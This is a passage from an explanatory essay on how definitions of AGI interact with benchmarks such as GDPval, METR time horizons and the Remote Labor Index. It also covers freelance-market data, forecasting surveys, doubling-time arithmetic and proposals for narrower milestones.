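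Whether AI had met an AGI threshold of "more than half of economically valuable tasks" by November 2026 therefore depended on the benchmark. AI had passed the threshold on GDPval almost a year earlier but still fell short on the Remote Labor Index, and neither set of tasks is obviously the wrong one to use.

### What happened outside the tests

Measures of the wider economy have moved more slowly than any of these scores. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. A firm where AI does half the work counts the same in this share as one where it does very little.

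MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't show a corresponding increase.

Freelance markets can react faster because a client who no longer needs help doesn't post a job. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. Education, job history and ratings became less predictive of who got hired, and hourly rates became more predictive.

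Small jobs seem to have declined most. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. The market-wide fall may have causes other than AI, so the difference between the two figures is better evidence of AI's effect than either figure alone.

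Much of this decline came while AI was still failing nearly every project on the Remote Labor Index. Clients had presumably started using AI instead of freelancers for short translations and product descriptions, which are very different from a 29-hour animation project. A low automation rate on large projects therefore did not guarantee that freelancers' incomes were safe.

Other evidence suggests that work is changing as well as disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45% of digital freelancers reported more work than a year earlier and only 15% reported less, although 28.7% had been asked to lower their rates because of AI. This survey of working freelancers probably misses people who have already stopped freelancing.

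### Parts of jobs that the tests leave out

High scores may have limited effects because the tests omit the work AI does badly. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to clients or working in a team. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues made GDPval's prompts slightly more realistic by cutting them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

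Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which a researcher gave AI three tasks from his own job:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions were wrong.
- Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article. After giving it about forty comments, the researcher still thought it would be easier to start again.
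- ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a publishing system but made up the footnotes.

Slow adoption can't explain these failures, because the researcher was trying hard to use AI. Better models haven't solved the problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Epoch AI is only one employer, and its work is unusual, but the models included Fable 5.2, which had just set the record on the Remote Labor Index.

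Some important parts of jobs are also hard to include in any test. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. The model read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced the first issues of a service telling sales reps which park and water projects were coming up. An expert could grade those issues the same day, but it would take a year to find out whether customers would bring in $20,000. The post calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a definition that is based on computer tasks and, as the post acknowledges, excludes most actual jobs.

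### How long adoption should take

Epoch AI argues that GDPval has fallen short as an early indicator of automation, even though it was the most promising benchmark for that purpose. GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval, but the economic impact remained muted.

The best reply is that AI may be able to do work long before anyone can measure the effects. Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval for this reason. Electricity and computers spread slowly, so statistics on adoption and growth lagged behind what the technology could do. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and Epoch AI's essay appeared in early February. Many companies need longer than that to approve new software, so the economy would have looked much the same in February whether or not GDPval was a good guide to automation.

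Slow adoption becomes a weaker explanation as time passes, and a defender of GDPval should say how long a delay would count against the benchmark. It also doesn't explain the results for people who already use AI heavily. The programmers whose coding activity more than doubled had clearly adopted AI, but releases rose much less.

### When AI does 90% of the hours

Even if AI takes over most of a job, the steps left to humans can limit how much time it saves. Suppose AI learns to do the tasks that fill 36 hours of someone's 40-hour week. If the AI's work needed no checking, the person would have only four hours of work left.

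GDPval gives a rough estimate of how long checking takes. A professional needs 404 minutes for an average task in the public set, and reviewing an AI's version takes 109 minutes, or 27% as long. At that rate, checking 36 hours' worth of work takes 9.7 hours. GPT-5.2 Pro lost 26% of comparisons, and if the person also has to redo that share of the work, it takes another 9.4 hours. With the other 4 hours of work, the week comes to 23.1 hours, so AI saves 42% of the time instead of 90%.

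More generally, if AI does a share a of the hours, checking takes a fraction c of the original time, and people redo a fraction r of the work, the share of hours left is:

1 − a + a(c + r)

Even if the AI never failed, and r were therefore zero, 13.7 hours would remain. That would fall to four hours only if the person stopped checking. The benefits could therefore arrive suddenly when people come to trust a system, perhaps well after it has become good enough.

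Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation for GPT-5. It produced deliverables 90 times faster than professionals, but the speedup fell to 1.12 times once they included the time spent reviewing its work and redoing what failed. They think the lower figure understates the gain somewhat, since human work needs review too and people get faster at checking AI work. But it also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the gain.

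Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results fit this explanation. Writing code faster doesn't speed up deciding what to build, testing it with users or getting approval to release it. The PYMNTS survey also found that clients had asked 36.6% of digital freelancers to fix or finish work produced by AI. But the software results could also have arisen because some of the extra code had little value or went into internal tools that companies never release.

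Epoch AI expects that when AI removes one bottleneck of this kind, another will appear. For example, its staff prepare for podcasts by writing questions. If AI learned to write better questions, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation. People often don't notice the next bottleneck until they reach it, so those who treat a job as "just" a certain task, and predict when AI will do that task, tend to underestimate how long the job will last.

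The argument gives stronger support for an occupation surviving than for everyone in it keeping their job. In the example, an employer could get the same work done with 42% fewer hours. To keep all its staff at 40 hours a week, it would need about 73% more work.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about organisations that use AI as fully as they can:

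| Main cause of the gap | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Tests leave out parts of jobs | AI fails at whole jobs even when a keen employer gives it full access and context |
| Adoption is slow | Early adopters produce much more than similar firms, and the others catch up without needing a better model |
| Human steps are the bottleneck | Staff spend more of their time checking and approving, and output rises when the firm adds reviewers or removes approvals |

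The causes may well differ between industries. Missing parts of jobs look like the main problem at Epoch AI, and human bottlenecks are a plausible problem in software. The low Census figure suggests that many other firms have barely started using AI. To better separate the last two causes in the table, a company could give AI to some of its teams, give AI and extra reviewers to others, and compare how much finished work each group delivers. If the teams with extra reviewers delivered much more, checking was holding the other teams back.

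Upwork offers another test, because its clients can switch to AI without reorganising a company. According to Welingelichte Kringen, AI does best at the Remote Labor Index's sound effects, logos, reports and data collection, and worst at projects with many files that have to agree, such as building plans. If demand for freelance logos collapses in 2027 while demand for building plans holds up, the index will have identified work that AI can take over. If clients keep paying people for logos at the same rate, despite cheap AI that evaluators rate as equally good, either the evaluators are missing something clients care about or even these clients are slow to switch. Asking clients who had tried AI why they went back to a freelancer would help distinguish between these explanations.

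## What a threshold can tell a forecaster

Forecasting AGI requires turning a definition into an event with a date. Published median forecasts for such events range from 2027 to 2116. People disagree about how quickly AI will improve, but a surprising amount of this range comes from how the questions are worded.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting site that combines the predictions of anyone who wants to take part. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests for a single system:

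- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat with a system and try to tell whether it is a person
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- do better than 75% of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

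The system also has to be able to discuss what it is doing, so four separate programs wouldn't count.

A second question, about the "first general AI system", has stricter criteria. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It also has to answer questions correctly across many academic subjects and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

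In July 2026, the Metaculus median was September 2027 for the first question and November 2030 for the second, so the change in wording moved the date by about three years. Nine months earlier, the medians were October 2027 and June 2033. In those nine months, the median for the second, harder question moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the median for the first moved only one month.

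One possible reason is that the easier question now depends more on whether anyone runs the tests than on what AI can do. When the Manifold question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. One trader bet against it because the criteria include the game Montezuma's Revenge and require a single system. AI companies have little commercial reason to train their best models on an old video game, so a capable system could exist for years without meeting the criteria.

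The opposite mistake is also possible if a developer trains a model specifically for these four tests. An older version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the term AGI in its title, so someone who read only the title could easily have taken its date for a forecast of something much broader.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of question to produce early dates. A forecasting site needs criteria that people can check, which narrows the target, and narrower targets are usually easier to reach.

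### One survey, two dates

The cleanest evidence about wording comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

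The median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. This 69-year gap is hard to make sense of. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, and full automation should come no later than HLMI, or at most slightly later. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of researchers are unlikely to explain the gap.

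The order of the questions may have affected the answers, because researchers considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before giving a date for full automation. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job probably brings to mind obstacles that the word "task" doesn't. Some researchers may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Even Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but researchers would have to expect a lot of disruption for this to explain the 69-year gap.

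We can't tell from these results which date is closer to what the researchers believe. Many of them may have had no settled view and come up with a number on the spot. Someone who quotes 2047 as the experts' forecast for AGI is therefore choosing one of two conflicting answers. A better survey would ask each researcher both questions, point out any conflict and let them revise their answers.

Surveys like this are more useful for tracking changes in opinion. The previous year's medians were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation, so they moved 13 and 48 years earlier. A later survey put the HLMI median at 2042. But these comparisons require the same wording each time, since Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years within a single definition.

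The review by Sarma and colleagues mixes two definitions of HLMI. Its summary defines HLMI as outperforming humans at every task, but a later chapter uses an older survey's wording, which requires AI only to do "most human professions" as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did most of the drafting and that people checked it. The medians they report are still useful, but the original surveys are a more reliable source for the definitions.

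### Separating definitions from people

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is also demanding, requiring AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports that the median expert on its panel saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050.

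Readers can easily overlook that a median date of 2050 may assume AGI arrives before 2100. If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050. This is approximate because it combines medians from different people's answers.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is roughly an AI that could take over all the programming at a company trying to build AGI. The group gets its dates from a model of AI progress rather than a poll.

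| Event | What has to happen | Who or what produced the date | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One system passes four tests, including a video game | About 1,800 Metaculus users | September 2027 |
| First general AI system | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | About 1,900 Metaculus users | November 2030 |
| Automated coder | AI can do all the programming at an AGI company | AI Futures model | Between 2028 and 2050, depending on one parameter |
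| HLMI, 2023 survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers | 2047 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Full automation of labour, 2023 survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers | 2116 |

Metaculus users and the institute's experts answered different questions, so the gap of about 19 years in this table, from November 2030 to 2050, combines differences between definitions with differences between people. It doesn't show that Metaculus users are 19 years more optimistic. Separating the two effects would require asking both groups both questions. If Metaculus users gave a median of 2040 for the institute's definition, for example, about nine of the 19 years would come from the definition and ten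 from the people.

Different groups can give similar medians when they answer the same question. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and their median was 2047, only three years earlier than the experts'. But even when medians are similar, forecasters within each group can disagree widely. On Metaculus, the middle half of the forecast for the first general AI system runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a range more than twice as wide as the gap between the site's two medians.

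In its 2025 survey, the institute asked experts about a much clearer outcome, whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Better definitions would make disagreements like this one visible but wouldn't resolve them.

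### From 16 hours to one month

A threshold based on task length allows a different kind of forecast, because METR has measured a trend. If a horizon is now h hours and doubles every D days, the number of days until it reaches H hours is:

D × log₂(H/h)

METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and the one-month threshold is 167 working hours. Since log₂(167/16) is about 3.4, the horizon has to double 3.4 times. How long this takes depends on which part of METR's data one uses to estimate the doubling time:

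| Doubling time | Period of the data | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | About 300 days | March 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | About 440 days | July 2027 |
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | About 700 days | April 2028 |

METR added the model to its chart on 8 May. The first two doubling times come from *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR later corrected a mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to 20%, so the recent doubling time was probably slightly longer than published.

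These dates assume that the starting point is right, that the doubling time stays constant, and that the trend continues on tasks far longer than any METR has tested. The starting point is uncertain because METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. If the model's true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the table comes forward by one doubling time, or between 89 and 207 days. Even if all three assumptions hold, the dates are only for succeeding half the time on self-contained software and research tasks.

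In 2025, when the longest horizon was 110 minutes, Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for a one-month horizon. Their 80% interval starts in mid-2028 and ends in mid-2030 in one part of the paper and mid-2031 in another. Using only the trend since 2024, they put about half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in this estimate because it relied on just seven models.

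Their dates based on the longer trend now look late. If horizons had kept doubling every 207 days after OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025, they would have reached about seven hours by May 2026, less than half of METR's lower bound for Mythos.

Kwa and colleagues warn that their interval mostly reflects noise in the data. It excludes what they consider the larger sources of uncertainty, which are whether the trend will change and whether the results apply to real work. A forecaster can therefore accept the arithmetic and still doubt that anything important will happen on the resulting date.

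### How much time a change of definition is worth

The same formula gives the delay from choosing a stricter threshold. If the new definition makes every measured horizon k times shorter, AI needs log₂(k) more doublings to reach the same number of hours. The table applies this to three choices for which METR has estimated k:

| Change of definition | Horizons become | Extra doublings | Delay if horizons double every 89 days | Delay if they double every 207 days |
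|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside contractors to people who maintain the code | 5 to 18 times shorter | 2.3 to 4.2 | 7 to 12 months | 16 to 28 months |
| From 50% to 80% reliability | 4 to 6 times shorter | 2 to 2.6 | 6 to 8 months | 14 to 18 months |
| From software to using a computer screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | 5.3 to 6.6 | 16 to 19 months | 3 to 3.8 years |

Changing the human baseline can therefore move the forecast date more than raising the threshold from 16 hours to one month does. With a doubling time of 207 days and the largest gap between contractors and maintainers, a one-month horizon would arrive in August 2030 instead of April 2028. But this is close to a worst case, because the gap probably shrinks on longer projects.

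The reliability delay is better supported as a guide to the trend, because Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80% reliability (204 days) as at 50%. The computer-use delay assumes that horizons grow as quickly for computer use as for software, but they could grow faster if developers fix a specific weakness such as poor vision. Adding up all three delays would also be a mistake, because nobody has measured how the factors combine.

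The faster AI improves, the less these choices affect the date. Two people whose task-length thresholds differ by a factor of ten would disagree by about ten months if horizons doubled every 89 days, and by almost two years if they doubled every 207 days.

### When the doubling time changes

All these calculations assume exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. METR assumes this too when it fits its trend, and reports that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date. METR also considered a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. It found no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where growth stops.

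Kwa and colleagues think that training models specifically to act as agents, and eventually using AI to automate AI research, would probably speed up the trend. Limits on computing power could slow it down. An infinite horizon would require faster-than-exponential growth.

A small change in the doubling time can matter enormously over many doublings. Suppose the next doubling takes 120 days and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The total time for n doublings is then:

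120 × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

When r is exactly 1, this becomes 120 × n. The table compares constant doublings with doublings that get 10% shorter or longer each time:

| Each doubling takes | 3 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 325 days | 2.1 years | 2.9 years |
| The same time | 360 days | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 397 days | 5.2 years | 18.8 years |

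After three doublings, the first and last rows differ by only 72 days. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which is a whole doubling, or 120 days in this example, so it would be very hard to tell from a year of data which row describes the real trend. But after 20 doublings the difference is 16 years. In the first row, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 years, because infinitely many doublings take a total of only 1,200 days.

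The AI Futures model is much more detailed than this, but it is similarly sensitive. Thomas Kwa writes in his note for METR that one parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050. He adds that there is little data on how much faster than exponential the growth will be.

A forecaster therefore learns little from a single date produced by such a model without knowing the value of this parameter and the reasons for choosing it. The model is still useful for showing where forecasters disagree. Two people who forecast 2029 and 2045 may agree on what AI can do today and disagree only about whether the next few doublings will be easier or harder than the last few.

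### What a threshold date doesn't settle

Even a perfect forecast of when a system will meet a threshold would leave important questions unanswered, including how much the system will cost to run. The definition of HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people, but the Metaculus tests and METR's time horizons do not. If a system could organise the invented firm's warehouse move as well as a specialist but cost $20,000 to run, it would meet a threshold based on ability alone, but the firm would still pay a specialist $4,500 to do the work.

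Another is how long it takes people to adopt the system. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, companies build it into widely used products, and society starts to change measurably. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After electricity reached American factories, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory, so neither example is a reliable guide to how long companies would take to adopt AGI.

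Uneven abilities also make a single date misleading. A threshold that requires AI to do every occupation is met only when AI can do the hardest one. If AI could do nine of ten occupations by 2030 and the tenth by 2050, the forecast would be 2050 for "every occupation" but 2030 or earlier for "most occupations". Someone who planned for unemployment using only the later date would prepare far too late.

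Dangerous abilities may also appear before AGI, and before a developer releases the model that has them. Sarma and colleagues therefore want security measures to respond to demonstrated abilities. They think policies on jobs can respond more to observed economic effects, but add that governments have to prepare support for workers in advance because new programmes take years to set up.

Forecasters also can't infer from the date of AGI what will happen next. If AI systems then automated AI research, they might become far more capable than people within months, or hardware and other bottlenecks might hold them back for a decade or more. A government would need very different plans for these two cases, even if AGI arrived on the same day in both. Metaculus sensibly has a separate question about how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence, but all the problems with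 the definition of weakly general AI also affect the answer.

### Narrower milestones

If one threshold can't serve all these purposes, forecasters could use several narrower ones. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, proposed four criteria for them in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, when GPT-4 was a leading model. A good milestone should:

- be clear and easy to evaluate
- indicate a real impact on the economy and society
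- measure what people care about, rather than something easier to test
- be impossible to meet through a fluke or a trick.

These criteria often conflict. Metaculus's tests for weakly general AI are fairly clear, but passing them wouldn't have much impact. Meeting the definition in OpenAI's Charter would transform the economy, but people could argue for years about whether a system had met it.

Newman's example of a trick is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter. It technically met the milestone of an AI writing a published work of fiction, but it was probably published only because a computer had written it. His example of an easier test is the bar exam, which GPT-4 could pass although it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs.

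He therefore prefers real work, but this creates a problem he calls self-pollution. Many open-source software projects have public lists of requested improvements, and one could measure the share that AI can complete. But once AI is good at the easy ones, people will use it to complete them, and only the hard ones will remain on the list. AI's success rate could stay close to zero however much AI improved. Freelance sites have the same problem, because clients stop posting jobs that AI can do.

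David Glazer, who commented on Newman's post, suggested counting how many of the improvements people had already accepted were made by AI without human help. This would measure the combined effect of widely available AI tools, with some delay, but it couldn't test a particular new model. Another option is to use a fixed set of past projects, as the Remote Labor Index does. Newman doubted that this would work for open-source software, because someone would still have to judge the solutions and the answers could end up in training data.

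Newman also suggested measuring the length of software project that AI can complete, from one hour to one month, which is close to what METR later did. He noted that every human attempt at a one-month task takes a month of someone's work. If METR wanted three successful attempts at each of 100 such tasks, and people succeeded about half the time, as they did on its longer tasks, it would need roughly 50 person-years of work. This is a major reason forecasters may have to extrapolate when they most want a measurement.

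He thought only two of his milestones met all four criteria: getting top marks in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a house the robot had never seen. The Putnam is a questionable choice by his own standards, because a competition is the kind of easier test he warns about. Mathematics has since provided a good example of the problem. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on its hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Two months later, none of the models Epoch AI tested met its standard for an employee.

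The laundry milestone is better because a robot that could do laundry in several unfamiliar homes would clearly be useful. But it is informative only about physical work, so a government worried about cyberattacks would need a different milestone.

Sarma and colleagues recommend milestones that prompt decision-makers to reassess their plans. Their two examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Arguably, AI had already met the first by April 2026, when METR announced its early MirrorCode results, although the agents rebuilt existing programs rather than designing new ones. That first milestone would be much more useful if it specified which kinds of project count, how often AI has to succeed and how much help it may have.

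The second is also hard to check from outside an AI company. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but Claude worked under human supervision and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Whether "leading" work under supervision counts as substantially automating it also depends on the definition. An outside auditor with access to the company's records could at least apply the same rule every few months.

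Sarma and colleagues propose reviewing plans when AI reaches such a milestone, rather than letting the milestone trigger a policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams and many other tests that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. Reviewing plans seems right for broad questions such as the future of work, but less convincing for specific dangers. If a company has already decided that it can't safely release a model with a certain ability, it could waste valuable time by waiting for another discussion after the model shows that ability.

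Narrow milestones also let forecasters find out whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on events 6 to 24 months away, so that people can give more weight to forecasters with good records. They cite an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected predictions of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on some of the tests, including one in mathematics. By the second year, AI researchers' predictions had improved, but the superforecasters were still too pessimistic.

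Forecasters who predict test scores well may not predict AGI well, because AGI is a vaguer event and probably further away. They could build a more relevant record by predicting intermediate events that matter in themselves. For the invented firm, these might be whether AI will be able to negotiate next year's supplies without help, whether it will be able to do so for less than $3,000, and whether the firm will let it. If AI passes the first two and the firm still hires a negotiator, forecasters who predicted all three will learn that they judged the technology better than the firm's willingness to use it.
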